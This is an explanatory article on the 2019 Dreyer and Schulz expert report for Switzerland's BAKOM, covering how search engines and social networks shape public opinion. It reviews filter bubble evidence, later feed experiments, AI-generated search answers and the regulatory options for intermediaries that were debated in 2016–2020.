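# The 2019 Dreyer and Schulz Report to the Swiss Regulator BAKOM on AI, Intermediaries and the Public Sphere

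## Why BAKOM commissioned the report

*Künstliche Intelligenz, Intermediäre und Öffentlichkeit* ("Artificial Intelligence, Intermediaries and the Public Sphere") is a 2019 expert report on how search engines and social networks affect public communication and influence how people form opinions. Two German media lawyers, Stephan Dreyer and Wolfgang Schulz, wrote it for BAKOM, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, which prepares and carries out the government's media policy. The report came early in a Swiss debate that has led to a draft platform law, which the government put out for consultation in October 2025, according to BAKOM's *Digital intermediaries and communication platforms* (2026).

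Schulz was director of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI), in Hamburg and a research director at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. Dreyer was a senior researcher in media law and media governance at HBI. Later writers often credit the report to HBI alone, but the two institutes delivered it jointly. *Künstliche Intelligenz, Medien & Öffentlichkeit* (2019), a paper by a BAKOM project group, names both institutes in its bibliography entry for the report, with HIIG first.

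The confusion is understandable because HBI has been HIIG's "integrated co-operation partner" since 2011, when three Berlin institutions founded HIIG, and the staff list in HIIG's *Research Report 2019* (2019) includes Schulz. But the list does not include Dreyer, and HIIG left the BAKOM report out of its publications for the year, though it listed another paper by Schulz and Dreyer, on European data protection law and automated decisions. Both men knew the subject well. Schulz and Dankert (2016) had examined the power of information intermediaries, and Schulz and Dreyer had both contributed to a 2017 expert opinion for the German government's media report.

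### Intermediaries and algorithmic selection

"Intermediaries" are services that stand between the people who make content and the people who read or watch it. According to a chapter in Öffentliche IT's *(Un)berechenbar*, a volume on algorithms in state and society, the German word *Intermediäre* had become the usual academic term in Germany for services that filter and pass on content. BAKOM cites Dreyer and Schulz for the term and gives Google, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X) as examples. Such companies produce little or no content of their own, but select, rank, filter, bundle and spread what others have made.

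They do most of this automatically, by algorithmic selection. Mediachange, a University of Zurich research group that surveyed Swiss internet users on the subject in the winter of 2018–19, defines algorithmic selection as "the assignment of relevance to selected pieces of information". In practice, according to Dreyer and Schulz, the operator tries to predict which available items a particular user will find interesting at a particular moment.

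Suppose a woman in Bern opens her news feed on a social network, and her friends and the pages she follows have published 300 new posts since her last visit. She will look at perhaps twenty. The software estimates how likely she is to react to each post, using records of what she and similar users did before. Say the company counts a "like" as one point and a comment as five. A newspaper article on the coming referendum has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A friend's angry post about parking fees has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 6 per cent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. The parking post therefore appears above the article, and if enough other posts also score above 0.30, she never sees the article.

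The example uses invented numbers and far fewer signals than a real system, but in both, no editor compares the posts to judge which is more important, and the ranking depends heavily on the weights. If the company in the example had counted a comment as two points, the article would have come first. The weights are a business decision, and the user cannot see them.

Artificial intelligence comes up in the estimates. BAKOM's project group hardly separated AI from algorithms in general, and its examples are mostly software for ranking, recommending and recognizing images, along with programs that turn tables of data into short texts. Chatbots appear only as a way of delivering news. "AI" in the 2019 report therefore means something different from the language models that readers may now have in mind.

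The order of posts on a phone matters to BAKOM, a communications office, because it can affect the public sphere, or *Öffentlichkeit* in the report's German title. The public sphere is the part of social life in which people discuss matters of common concern, and a democracy needs it for open argument about its values and goals. For a long time, newspapers, radio and television largely produced it, under rules that were public and open to dispute. According to BAKOM, over roughly the ten years before 2019, people came to receive more and more of their content, including the mass media's own, through intermediaries. Dreyer and Schulz describe the intermediaries' selection systems as a bottleneck on the way to available knowledge because they determine what people can find and how prominently it appears.

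### What Swiss law covered, and what it left out

Article 4 of the Radio and Television Act of 24 March 2006 requires Swiss broadcasters to respect human dignity and fundamental rights, present facts fairly and protect minors. An independent complaints authority, known by its German initials UBI, supervises their content. The online services of SRG SSR, the public broadcaster, fall under the same programme rules. In its explanatory report on the SRG licence of August 2018, the government extended the broadcaster's quality controls to working processes, including any algorithms, as far as such control is possible.

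The press had no comparable statute. Newspapers, and journalists in general, were subject to a code of conduct that the industry had written and the Swiss Press Council applied. From 1 January 2019, the Council's remit also included articles that software had written or helped to write. The general law on defamation, racial discrimination and incitement to crime also applied to the media, as it did to everyone else.

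BAKOM's project group concluded that these rules were enough for the mass media. The publisher is responsible for an item whether a journalist or a program drafted it. As of August 2019, the Press Council, the UBI and the two highest federal courts that might hear such a case had not yet ruled on a concrete question about AI in journalism, so the group based its conclusion on the wording of the rules rather than on past rulings.

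Intermediaries were subject to general laws, such as those on defamation, but Switzerland had no specific rules on how they used algorithms or AI, and no plan to align itself with European law on the point. Nor did any professional code commit search engines or social networks to the common good in the way the Press Council's code commits newspapers. A Swiss viewer who thought a television report on a referendum was unfair could complain to the UBI, but someone whose feed had buried every report on that referendum had no equivalent body to turn to.

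The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, knew about the gap and had decided not to close it. It had published a first report on the legal basis for social media in 2013, in response to a request by the member of parliament Viola Amherd. In a second report, published on 10 May 2017, it concluded that social media required no additional regulation for the time being.

The Federal Council accepted that false news and social bots (automated accounts that pose as people) were a danger to the democratic formation of opinion, and it noted that Swiss legal scholars took the problems with bots seriously. But it found the overall situation too unclear to say whether the state should regulate social media. It preferred to rely on the industry's self-regulation and to watch developments at home and abroad. Because it had postponed the decision for lack of knowledge, there was reason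 to commission research.

The government held to that line over the next two years. In August 2018, it replied to a parliamentary question about false news by saying that existing law allowed the authorities to combat false news, that private individuals would always make some exaggerated or untrue claims, and that voters could be trusted to judge them. In March 2019, the Federal Chancellor, Walter Thurnherr, told the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, that the authorities were in contact with Facebook and other intermediaries before that autumn's elections and planned no legal measures on election advertising.

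Some members of parliament were less patient. They had put forward proposals on hate speech, on algorithms and fundamental rights, and on protecting votes from the misuse of personal data. Most had no prospect of changing the law, though parliament did pass on to the government some motions about enforcing the law against intermediaries. The Federal Media Commission (EMEK), an expert body that advises the government, argued in January 2018 that intermediaries shape people's view of reality as much as journalistic media do, using algorithms that are built for commercial ends and that outsiders cannot inspect. A year later it added that platforms could intervene directly in election campaigns through targeted advertising, and in May 2019 it held a discussion on how to govern them. Germany, France and the United Kingdom were meanwhile drafting or passing laws of their own. The Swiss government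 wanted to wait and EMEK doubted that it could, but neither had much evidence about Switzerland.

### The federal working group on AI

The occasion for taking the question up again came from outside media policy, when the Federal Council set up an interdepartmental working group on artificial intelligence in September 2018 as part of its "Digital Switzerland" strategy. The group was to survey what the federal administration was already doing about AI, identify where more was necessary, and consider how to make the use of AI transparent and responsible. The State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SBFI) led the group, and Gregor Haefliger chaired it. The group's report to the Federal Council, SBFI's *Herausforderungen der künstlichen Intelligenz*, names members from across the administration, including the foreign ministry, the statistics office, the economic affairs secretariat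 and the defence procurement agency, with Thomas Schneider representing BAKOM.

Project groups did the detailed work, each on its own subject. BAKOM took media and the public sphere and wrote its paper, dated 16 August 2019, with help from the Federal Chancellery, the government's staff office. The paper covered only activities directly connected with public debate and left questions such as the use of personal data partly to other groups. BAKOM had to determine whether existing rules and current work sufficiently covered the challenges of AI in the mass media and among intermediaries.

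BAKOM probably commissioned the 2019 report for the working group, but the record does not prove it. BAKOM states that it commissioned the study and lists it among its studies on platforms and public communication in Switzerland. It describes its part in the working group separately and does not connect the two. The project group stated that it had written its own paper for the working group, but did not explain why BAKOM had commissioned Dreyer and Schulz's report. The project group's use of the report suggests a connection. Its chapter on intermediaries cites the report at almost every step, from the definition of the subject to the question of legal responsibility. Two commissioned studies also appeared in the months when the project group needed them, and together they covered the two halves of its paper, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

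The report's exact date is uncertain because BAKOM gives only the year, both in the project group's bibliography and in the list of studies in BAKOM's *Basic research* (2026). But the project group quoted the 2019 report by page number, so Dreyer and Schulz had handed over a complete text by 16 August 2019.

### The companion study on journalism

Goldhammer, Dieterich and Prien completed the other commissioned study, *Artificial intelligence, media and public* (2019), for the consultancy Goldmedia in April of that year. They studied algorithmic journalism, in which software carries out at least one of the three steps of news work: gathering information, producing the item, and distributing it. They found that such software was rapidly changing all three steps for every kind of content, from data and text to photographs, video and audio.

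Drawing on the study, BAKOM described how Swiss media were already using AI. The publisher Tamedia had a monitoring tool called Tadam that picked up breaking news and translated it on request. The news agency Keystone-SDA used a program named Lena to turn official voting data into texts of 400 to 600 characters, producing some 2,200 reports in German and French on the results of a popular vote in every Swiss municipality. Tamedia's equivalent, Tobi, wrote about 40,000 articles on the votes of 25 November 2018 for roughly 100,000 users. The *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* offered an app that selected news according to each reader's habits, which its developers had programmed to include some surprises. SRG SSR used AI for transcription and research but not to create content.

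This automation was modest. Lena and Tobi could generate articles about votes because the data came in structured tables, as did data on sport, weather and stock prices. Goldhammer and colleagues had so far seen no loss of journalistic quality. They expected self-learning systems to overcome the dependence on structured data in time, and named the risks this would bring, chiefly the automated manipulation of existing content and the mass production and spread of false content. This part of the subject has changed the most since then. A later study for BAKOM, *Governance von KI im Journalismus*, takes the launch of ChatGPT in autumn 2022 as its starting point.

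The two studies thus divided the field by who selects the content, with Goldmedia covering newsrooms and Dreyer and Schulz covering intermediaries. The two areas overlap technically, because a newspaper app that learns from a reader's clicks works much like a social network's feed. But a publisher with a journalistic code and a complaints procedure is responsible for the app, whereas in Switzerland in 2019 a company with its own terms of use was responsible for the feed.

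## What the report found about intermediaries and opinion formation

Dreyer and Schulz concluded that intermediaries have a large potential to influence opinion, but they found little sign of filter bubbles, the harm people feared most. Readers can follow their argument in the passages that BAKOM's project group quoted or paraphrased, with page numbers, in August 2019. Most of the examples attached to the paraphrases are the group's own.

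Dreyer and Schulz begin their argument with the bottleneck that selection software forms between users and available knowledge. They write that the information that gets through can be "theoretically diverse and objective, but also one-sided and wrong". Selection therefore does not inherently lead to either result. A search about an upcoming referendum could bring up five newspapers with five different views, or five pages from the same campaign.

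### Who can use the bottleneck

Dreyer and Schulz distinguished the actors who might influence public opinion by how openly they do it. Newspapers and broadcasters openly try to influence it. Their audiences know this and can allow for it, and the law tries to stop any one outlet from becoming too powerful, for instance by limiting media concentration.

Intermediaries signal that they only, or mainly, try to predict what users want to see. If a company pursues its own political or economic aims while giving this impression, it may be abusing its position. BAKOM gave two examples: platforms that experiment with prompts to vote, and "dark ads", which are paid election advertisements aimed at chosen groups without a proper label.

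Outsiders can also exploit the ranking. In the invented news feed described earlier, a comment counted for five points and a "like" for one. A campaign that notices this can use fake accounts to comment on its own posts, and the software will rank those posts higher even though nobody at the company chose to favour them. Dreyer and Schulz saw a difficult boundary between legitimate and improper tactics. Freedom of expression includes the choice of how to distribute an opinion, so a campaign that words its headlines to do well in a search engine is exercising a right. At some point such tactics become an improper influence on how people form opinions, and it is unclear how far the intermediary should be responsible for them.

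Dreyer and Schulz also gave real weight to the considerable benefits of intermediaries. Intermediaries give users access to information that other people have published and help them find their way through it. They connect groups with shared interests, make it easier to join public debates, and tailor what they show to each person's needs. For many purposes, people could not exercise their communication rights online without them. Other rights depend on communication rights, since someone who wants to organise a demonstration, practise a religion with others or run a business usually has to reach people first.

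This makes a simple verdict on intermediaries impossible, since the same ranking that hides one association's appeal may be the only reason anyone finds another's. It also makes bad performance more serious, which raises the question of legal responsibility. According to Dreyer and Schulz, an intermediary's potential for influence grows with its share of the audience. A ranking error on the search engine that most of the country uses affects what far more people can find than the same error on a site with a thousand users.

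### How many people, and how much effect

The report's main figure for Switzerland is that intermediaries played a part in giving 41 per cent of respondents access to news. BAKOM repeated the number without naming the survey, the year or the question. It also cited the 2018 yearbook of fög, a University of Zurich research centre, in which 50 per cent of people named social media as one of their news sources and 10 per cent as their main one. Intermediaries include search engines as well as social networks, so the share of people who get news through them should be at least as high as the share for social media alone. The 41 per cent figure is lower, so it probably comes from another survey or a narrower question. Readers can safely conclude little more from it than that a large minority of people got some news through intermediaries.

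Wide use of an intermediary does not prove that it affects opinions. Suppose 60 per cent of social media users vote yes in a referendum, against 50 per cent of non-users. Age alone could explain the gap. This would happen if 65 per cent of younger voters and 45 per cent of older voters said yes regardless of what they read, and three quarters of users were young, against one quarter of non-users. The yes vote would then be 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 45 = 60 per cent among users and 0.25 × 65 + 0.75 × 45 = 50 per cent among non-users, although the feed had changed nobody's vote. To find an effect, a researcher has to compare similar people who saw different rankings.

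The VOTO surveys of people who took part in Swiss federal votes consistently found that few had used social media to make up their minds, and that those few had not used it intensively. After the vote of 10 February 2019, Laurent Bernhard and Lukas Lauener wrote that Facebook and Twitter were still marginal in this respect. This evidence is useful but incomplete. Voters can more easily report having read the official booklet than having absorbed a mood from a feed over several months, and the surveys leave out people who did not vote.

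### Narrower or broader?

The filter bubble was the best-known theory of how ranking might do harm. Eli Pariser and Cass Sunstein, the American writers most associated with it, expected that software which learns from users' past behaviour would narrow what they see. If a user clicks on articles against a new tax, for example, the software offers more of them, and articles in favour gradually disappear. In an echo chamber, users exclude opposing views themselves, and the software only makes it easy.

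The opposing school of thought expected intermediaries to broaden the range of information people see. A person who used to read one newspaper now sees links from friends, relatives and colleagues, some of whom read other things, and someone who never looks for news may come across it. Dreyer and Schulz thought it evident that algorithms affect what information a user receives, but that whether they narrow or broaden it depends on how each system works and has to be settled empirically.

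Dreyer and Schulz judged that the research pointed away from a general filter bubble. Studies of what the services offered suggested a wider range of topics, and society's main agenda did not appear to be breaking up. BAKOM wrote in its summary that there was no robust evidence that filter bubbles exist, but in the body of its paper it wrote that the research indicated they do not generally arise. The second wording reports a finding rather than a lack of evidence, and the studies BAKOM cited support it only in part. BAKOM cited those studies directly, so they may not be the evidence Dreyer and Schulz used.

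The clearest problem is BAKOM's description of Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic's *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015) as a representative survey of users that pointed to a broadening of content. The study analysed users' activity rather than surveying them. The three researchers, who worked at Facebook, studied 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles, and compared the news that these users' friends shared with what the feed then showed and what the users clicked on.

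About 24 per cent of the hard news that liberals' friends shared came from the other side, compared with about 35 per cent for conservatives. The ranking algorithm then made these items slightly less likely to appear than items from the user's own side, by 8 per cent for liberals and 5 per cent for conservatives. Users' own choices about what to click narrowed the range further. This is good evidence against a sealed bubble, although the variety came from friends and the algorithm slightly reduced it.

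Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen's *Are people incidentally exposed to news on social media?* (2017) fits BAKOM's account better. They used online surveys from Italy, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and excluded people who went to social media for news on purpose. The remaining social media users, who might still come across news there, used more online news sources than people who did not use social media. The difference was larger among the young and those with little interest in news. However, the surveys relied on self-reports from a single point in time, and social media users may differ from non-users in ways the surveys did not measure.

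Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao, in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016), examined the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. Their result supports both schools. Articles reached through social networks and search engines were associated with greater political distance between readers, but also with more exposure to the side each reader liked less. Both can be true because a reader may see more extreme articles from their own side along with a few more from the other. Most reading came from people going directly to their favourite news sites.

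Citing this last study, BAKOM made an important exception for people with populist or extreme views and believers in conspiracy theories, who did seem to be closing themselves off. The exception may well be right, but Flaxman and colleagues studied the political leaning of what regular news readers read. They did not look at conspiracy theorists separately, so the study is weak evidence for a claim about that group.

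### What experiments have added

None of these studies tested the effect of changing people's feeds. Later studies did, and the first large results were reassuring. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched consenting American users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. The users saw different content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly.

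In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) found a way to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's help. For ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, they used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 participants. Participants' feelings towards the other party shifted by more than two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when they saw fewer such posts and colder when they saw more.

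Two points is a small change, and ten days is too short to show much about how long it lasts. But the participants were assigned at random, so the ranking caused it. The change came from the hostility of the posts rather than a filter bubble, and a measure of how many viewpoints a person sees would miss that hostility.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that the algorithm also affected opinions. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine, but did not change their party allegiance. People who switched it off showed no comparable change. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts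 after it was switched off. This suggests caution about the Facebook result, because turning an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects.

The 2019 finding on filter bubbles has held up reasonably well, but the idea that ranking has little direct effect on opinion has not. How far this applies to Switzerland is uncertain, because all three experiments took place in the United States, where two parties dominate. Switzerland has many parties, and its voters decide on individual questions several times a year.

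### From one-sided news to very little news

Swiss news habits have changed since the 2019 report. According to fög's *Jahrbuch Qualität der Medien* (2025), 15.3 per cent of people now name social media as their main source of news, including 27.7 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. News websites still lead in every age group under 55. Worldwide, more people now get news from social media and video platforms (54 per cent) than from news organisations' own sites and apps (51 per cent), as Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026) reported from that year's Digital News Report, an annual international survey.

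More worryingly, fög classes 46.4 per cent of the Swiss population as "news-deprived", meaning that they see hardly any news. That is 25 percentage points more than in 2009. In a survey of 1,757 people in German- and French-speaking Switzerland, this group answered 6.6 of 16 questions about current politics correctly, compared with 9.4 for one of the better-informed groups. People who got their news almost entirely from social media did slightly better than those who followed no news, but clearly worse than people with other news habits.

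That fits Fletcher and Nielsen's finding that people pick up some news by accident, and shows how little that news may amount to. It does not prove that social media made anyone less informed, since people with little interest in politics both know less and look for less news. But it does expose a gap in the 2019 debate, which was mostly about whether feeds offered a sufficient mix of views, even though a balanced feed can contain almost no news.

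### When the search engine writes the answer

The definition of an intermediary has held up less well than the evidence. Dreyer and Schulz wrote about services that predict which of *other people's* information a user will want. Schmidt, Merten and colleagues, in a 2017 working paper for HBI, likewise called search engines and social networks intermediaries because they give users access to content from many other sources.

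*Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Meinungsvielfalt* (Lewandowski, 2025), an expert opinion for the German media authorities, described how generative AI changes search engines. Users can ask longer and more exact questions in ordinary language and read the answer on the results page without visiting another site. The search engine generates that answer as a new text when the user asks. In 2019, a voter in Bern who searched for a referendum got a list of links to choose from. Now she may get three paragraphs on what the proposal would do, with the links underneath.

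Services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity are still partly intermediaries. When fög asked them 1,176 questions about current events, news media made up 73.2 per cent of the sources that ChatGPT listed and 66.5 per cent of Perplexity's. But nearly one answer in ten was partly or wholly false. One ChatGPT answer included the claim that the United States attacked Iraq in June 2025 with a United Nations mandate. An error like this is hard to describe as a ranking decision, because the company's software composed the false statement, which need not come from any of the listed newspapers.

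An AI answer also fits badly into Dreyer and Schulz's account of influence. A newspaper openly tries to inform and persuade, while an intermediary claims only to guess what the user wants. An AI answer informs in its own words but looks like a search result. Both its wording and its choice of sources can influence readers, who may never see the alternatives. Source lists help, but chatbots don't always provide them. Lewandowski found in May 2025 that ChatGPT often gave none, whereas both chatbots gave them for all of fög's news questions. The kind of question may explain the difference.

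At first, AI answers could either increase or reduce diversity. Lewandowski noted that an answer can bring together several positions that a user would not have looked up one by one. In the longer term, publishers may struggle to fund their content, because they depend on visitors for income. The studies he reviewed estimated that publishers lose between 18 and more than 50 per cent of their visitors. Parties, lobby groups and public relations agencies do not depend on that income, so they can keep supplying free material for the software to summarise. That would give Dreyer and Schulz's outsiders a new way to exploit the bottleneck without fake accounts.

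Dreyer and Schulz have since taken up this subject themselves. In the year ChatGPT was launched, they and eight others published *Von der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion zur kommunikativen KI* (Hepp, Loosen and colleagues, 2022). They argued that research should look beyond a single person's exchange with a machine to how automation changes communication across society.

Few people rely on chatbots for news yet. In Switzerland, 8.4 per cent had used one for news in the week before the 2025 survey, and in Germany the figure was 5 per cent in 2026, according to Leibniz-HBI's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026). These figures probably understate how many people get news from AI, because Google and Bing include AI answers in their ordinary results, where people who have never opened a chatbot read them.

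## The regulatory options of 2019 and the 2020 follow-up

Schulz had proposed rules for intermediaries three years before he and Dreyer reported to BAKOM. He developed them with Kevin Dankert, a colleague at HBI, for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, while Germany's federal and state governments were discussing how to update media law. *Die Macht der Informationsintermediäre* ("The Power of Information Intermediaries"; Schulz and Dankert, 2016) explains why competition law, a duty of neutrality and a duty to publish the algorithm would all be insufficient.

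Competition law can help when a search engine drops a website from its index for no understandable reason. In a September 2015 decision, Germany's Federal Cartel Office indicated that it would treat conduct as abuse if no legitimate business motive could explain it, for instance if it served only to punish someone. Competition law is harder to apply to ranking. It requires a market relationship and a company with market power, and it protects competition rather than public debate. Outsiders can also rarely prove why a site has dropped in the ranking.

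Neutrality fails as a standard because a search engine's whole service is to rank some pages above others, so unequal treatment cannot in itself be abuse.

Schulz and Dankert went through the steps of a search to explain why publishing the algorithm would achieve little. Managers first set maxims, which are general principles in ordinary language, such as "pages that other sites recommend are relevant". Programmers turn these into software. When a user types a query, one algorithm picks out every page in the index that has some connection with it, and another sorts these pages by relevance. Google used more than 200 signals for the sorting alone. The user's behaviour may then influence later searches.

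The system is so complex that even the company can hardly force three chosen pages to the top for the query "Bundestagswahl" (federal election) by adjusting the rules. It would have to override the result by hand. But it can change a maxim in a way that looks neutral and still makes some kinds of content more likely to rank high, and a reader of the code would hardly notice. Publishing the code would mostly help people who want to game the ranking, and it would expose trade secrets.

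### The 2016 proposals

Schulz and Dankert therefore focused on the maxims, the only stage at which a company states its aims. Users trust a search engine because they believe it searches for what they want, and the law could require the company to meet that expectation.

The main proposal was a duty of declaration, which would require intermediaries above a certain size to state what guides their selection. A service that supports a political, religious or ideological position would have to say so, and any other would have to commit to programming mainly in its users' interest. A statute could also prescribe parts of the declaration, such as limits on manually overriding results. Companies might also have to announce later changes in their orientation. These duties target hidden agendas and interfere little with free expression, since companies can keep their opinions and nobody has to delete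 anything.

Enforcement is the difficult part, because the maxims are so close to the core of the business that an authority could hardly inspect them, for legal and practical reasons. Schulz and Dankert suggested that an officer inside the company continuously check whether it kept to its declaration. This is a form of co-regulation, in which an industry applies rules within a framework that the state sets and supervises. They thought that a statute could establish the system, but that companies or their associations could also adopt it voluntarily.

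Schulz and Dankert also suggested outside monitoring as a supporting measure. Researchers can learn a good deal about a ranking through "algorithm auditing", for example by sending a service many test queries and comparing the results. This may require special technical access, so they wanted lawmakers to check for legal obstacles and consider exceptions for research.

The option for app stores is stricter, because the important decision there is whether to admit an app at all. Schulz and Dankert modelled it on a European provision that lets states require cable networks to carry certain channels. A store would have to admit journalistic apps under similar conditions, and might have to publish its admission criteria. Of all the 2016 options, this one interferes most with a company's freedom, because the company may have to carry content it does not want.

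The weakness of this approach is that a company can comply by doing what it declared, even if the declared practice is bad. The invented news feed described earlier, which put an angry post about parking fees above an article on the referendum, would probably pass, because the company could truthfully declare that it ranks posts by how likely each user is to react to them. The in-house officer also depends on the company for a salary. Schulz and Dankert called their paper an overview. They warned that lawmakers might regulate the services they understood best instead of the most dangerous ones, and saw the same tendency in their own work.

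### From fundamental rights to responsibility

The idea of a broken promise reappears in the 2019 report, where Dreyer and Schulz describe how an intermediary might abuse its position. Their broader reason for regulating is that people depend on intermediaries for their communication rights, so an intermediary that does its job badly can restrict fundamental rights in practice, even if no authority has banned anything. They wrote on page 21 that this raises a basic question for regulators about intermediaries' "legal and social responsibility".

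The argument has a gap because fundamental rights mainly bind the state, and Google is a private company. BAKOM closed it with Swiss constitutional law. Its project group cited Article 35 of the Federal Constitution for the state's duty to protect fundamental freedoms, including by creating the necessary legal structures. It also quoted a 1981 government dispatch, according to which lawmakers must give freedom of opinion the best possible chance of becoming a reality. The dispatch was about radio and television, and the project group extended it to search engines.

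The phrase "legal and social" also leaves open who should act. A company can meet a social responsibility by following an industry code, whereas a legal one needs a statute or a court. The project group credited Dreyer and Schulz with the question but not with any particular measure. Its range of responses, from doing nothing to state regulation, came from Saurwein, Just and Latzer. The duties of declaration, notice and internal control therefore come from the 2016 paper, which Dreyer did not write and which dealt with German law. They suggest what Schulz may have had in mind in 2019, but they are not the advice BAKOM received.

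### What other countries were trying

Other governments had already begun to answer the question. The German states' draft media treaty of June 2018 came closest to the 2016 proposals. It would require intermediaries with more than one million users a month to explain their main selection criteria where users could easily find them, and to disclose any specialisation in certain subjects. It would also bar intermediaries with particular market power from discriminating against journalistic content, and require social bots to be labelled.

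The transparency rule resembles a duty of declaration. The ban on discrimination goes further and faces the objection that every ranking treats pages unequally. The final treaty, which took effect in November 2020, partly avoids this problem by specifying that an influential intermediary discriminates if, among other things, it systematically departs from its own published criteria without good reason. The state media authorities enforce the ban, usually after a complaint from the affected publisher. In an August 2020 statement for HBI, Dreyer and Schulz (2020) pointed out that the states had again changed the text significantly without holding another consultation, so critics had not been able to examine the final rules as they had earlier versions.

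Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts, normally within 24 hours of a complaint. The Federal Office of Justice could fine them up to 50 million euros for handling complaints badly. This put free expression at risk because cautious companies might delete lawful posts as well. Schulz warned in *Roles and Responsibilities of Information Intermediaries* that such "overblocking" can go unnoticed, and noted that even people who wanted action against harmful content criticised the law for making platforms restrict speech on the state's behalf. Germany replaced most of the act in May 2024, when it adapted its law to the European Union's Digital Services Act.

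France leaves the most sensitive decisions to judges. In the three months before a general election or a referendum, a court can order hosting and internet providers to stop a false report that obviously threatens the orderly conduct of the vote. Social networks also have permanent duties, such as taking measures against false information and being open about how they use algorithms. A judge is a better safeguard than a company's complaints desk, but has to decide what is false during a campaign. BAKOM dated the law's adoption to October 2018. France enacted it on 22 December 2018, two days after the Constitutional Council limited the court orders to claims that are manifestly false or misleading.

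In the United Kingdom, a House of Commons committee investigated Facebook's conduct after the Brexit vote. In February 2019, it proposed a code of ethics for internet companies on harmful and illegal content, and an independent regulator with access to their security systems and algorithms. The government planned a law for a "safe internet". The term "harmful" is difficult because a lot of harmful speech is legal. The plans became the Online Safety Act of 2023, after the government dropped duties concerning content that is legal but harmful to adults.

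The Council of Europe's recommendation of March 2018 was the only one of these models addressed to Switzerland, which is a member. Its goal was for intermediaries to help people exercise their communication rights in a way that respects human rights. This goal is very close to Dreyer and Schulz's reasoning, but the recommendation is not binding.

BAKOM's project group did not think Switzerland necessarily needed a law like the German, French or British ones. Apart from the German draft treaty and the French transparency duties, the national models mainly dealt with removing content rather than with the 2019 report's main subject, which content people get to see. The NetzDG, for example, has no rule on the order of search results.

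### The 2020 report

Schulz and Dreyer's second report for BAKOM, *Governance of information intermediaries – challenges and solutions*, is about how to govern intermediaries, whereas the first was about their effects on the public sphere. BAKOM dates the published file to 8 October 2020 and offers it only in German. The report was one of several studies of the subject that BAKOM commissioned in that period, including legal studies on fundamental rights and on existing Swiss rules.

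The results of these studies appear together in BAKOM's *Intermediäre und Kommunikationsplattformen* (2021). According to its summary, several of the studies led to the conclusions that people in Switzerland have a right to be effectively protected from illegal hate speech and disinformation, and that users' rights against intermediaries need stronger safeguards. BAKOM does not specify in the summary which study contributed what, so neither conclusion can be attributed to Schulz and Dreyer in particular.

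The two conclusions can conflict, because protection from hate speech usually means that platforms delete more or faster, while users' rights are partly a defence against deletion. BAKOM noted that users often had no established state procedure for challenging a removal. Platforms' rules were often vague and changed quickly, so people might hold back critical comments that the rules allowed. A law that only demanded deletion would make these problems worse. If platforms also had to give reasons and hear appeals, users could at least find out about mistakes and contest them.

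Compared with the public parts of the 2019 argument, the emphasis had moved from ranking towards deletion. The filter bubble debate concerned software that quietly places one item above another. By 2021 BAKOM's main worries included hate speech, false information and what it called "quasi-censorship" by private companies. Part of the reason may be that people can notice and complain about a deleted post more easily than a lower position in a feed. But the change appears in BAKOM's summary of several studies, and it may reflect the other studies more than Schulz and Dreyer's.

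The preference for co-regulation lasted better. BAKOM observed that European lawmakers generally set the goals for platforms, let the companies choose the measures, and have a regulator check the results. This is close to what Schulz and Dankert wanted in 2016, with the important difference that an outside authority does the checking. Schulz thought it unfair to blame only politicians for the lack of a balanced approach, because researchers did not yet fully understand what intermediaries do or what effects different kinds of regulation might have. Co-regulation suits this uncertainty because a rule that sets the result but leaves the method open is easier to correct than one that prescribes a technique.

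### A news site loses its place

To see the differences, suppose that in March a search engine changes how it sorts results, and a small news site in Chur loses most of its visitors. Before the change, the site appeared in the top ten for 60 out of 100 test searches on cantonal politics. Now it appears for 15. Comparable news sites have dropped from 60 to 55 on average, so about 40 of the site's 45 lost top-ten places need an explanation specific to this site.

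The publisher knows this only if someone ran the same searches before March, which is the argument for monitoring. But the numbers are not enough to establish the reason. The site may be slow or full of advertising, or the company may dislike the publisher's reporting.

Competition law is of limited use, since the site is still in the index and the publisher would have to prove an illegitimate motive from outside the company. Under a duty of declaration, the outcome depends on the motive. A company that has promised to serve its users has kept that promise if it demoted the site because its pages take ten seconds to load, but has broken it if it demoted the site for criticising the company. An in-house officer could tell these cases apart by reading the internal instructions, though the publisher would have to trust the company's own employee. A duty to announce changes would help only if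 the company had altered its basic orientation, and the rule for app stores would not apply to search results.

If the site were German, the publisher could complain to a media authority under the final treaty. She would need to show, for instance, that the company had systematically ignored its published criteria, which would be harder if those criteria were vague. The NetzDG would not help her, because it covered illegal content on social networks. The French court order would not help either, because it can only stop false reports, although the transparency duties might help if they covered the service. The regulator that the British committee wanted could have examined the algorithm, but its task was to deal with harmful and illegal content. The Council of Europe's recommendation would give her a good argument but no procedure for pursuing a complaint.

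The remaining option, the stronger user rights recommended in BAKOM's studies, would help the publisher only if lawmakers let users challenge a lower ranking. She could then demand an explanation and appeal. If the rights cover only deleted content and blocked accounts, she has nothing to appeal against, because all her articles are still online.

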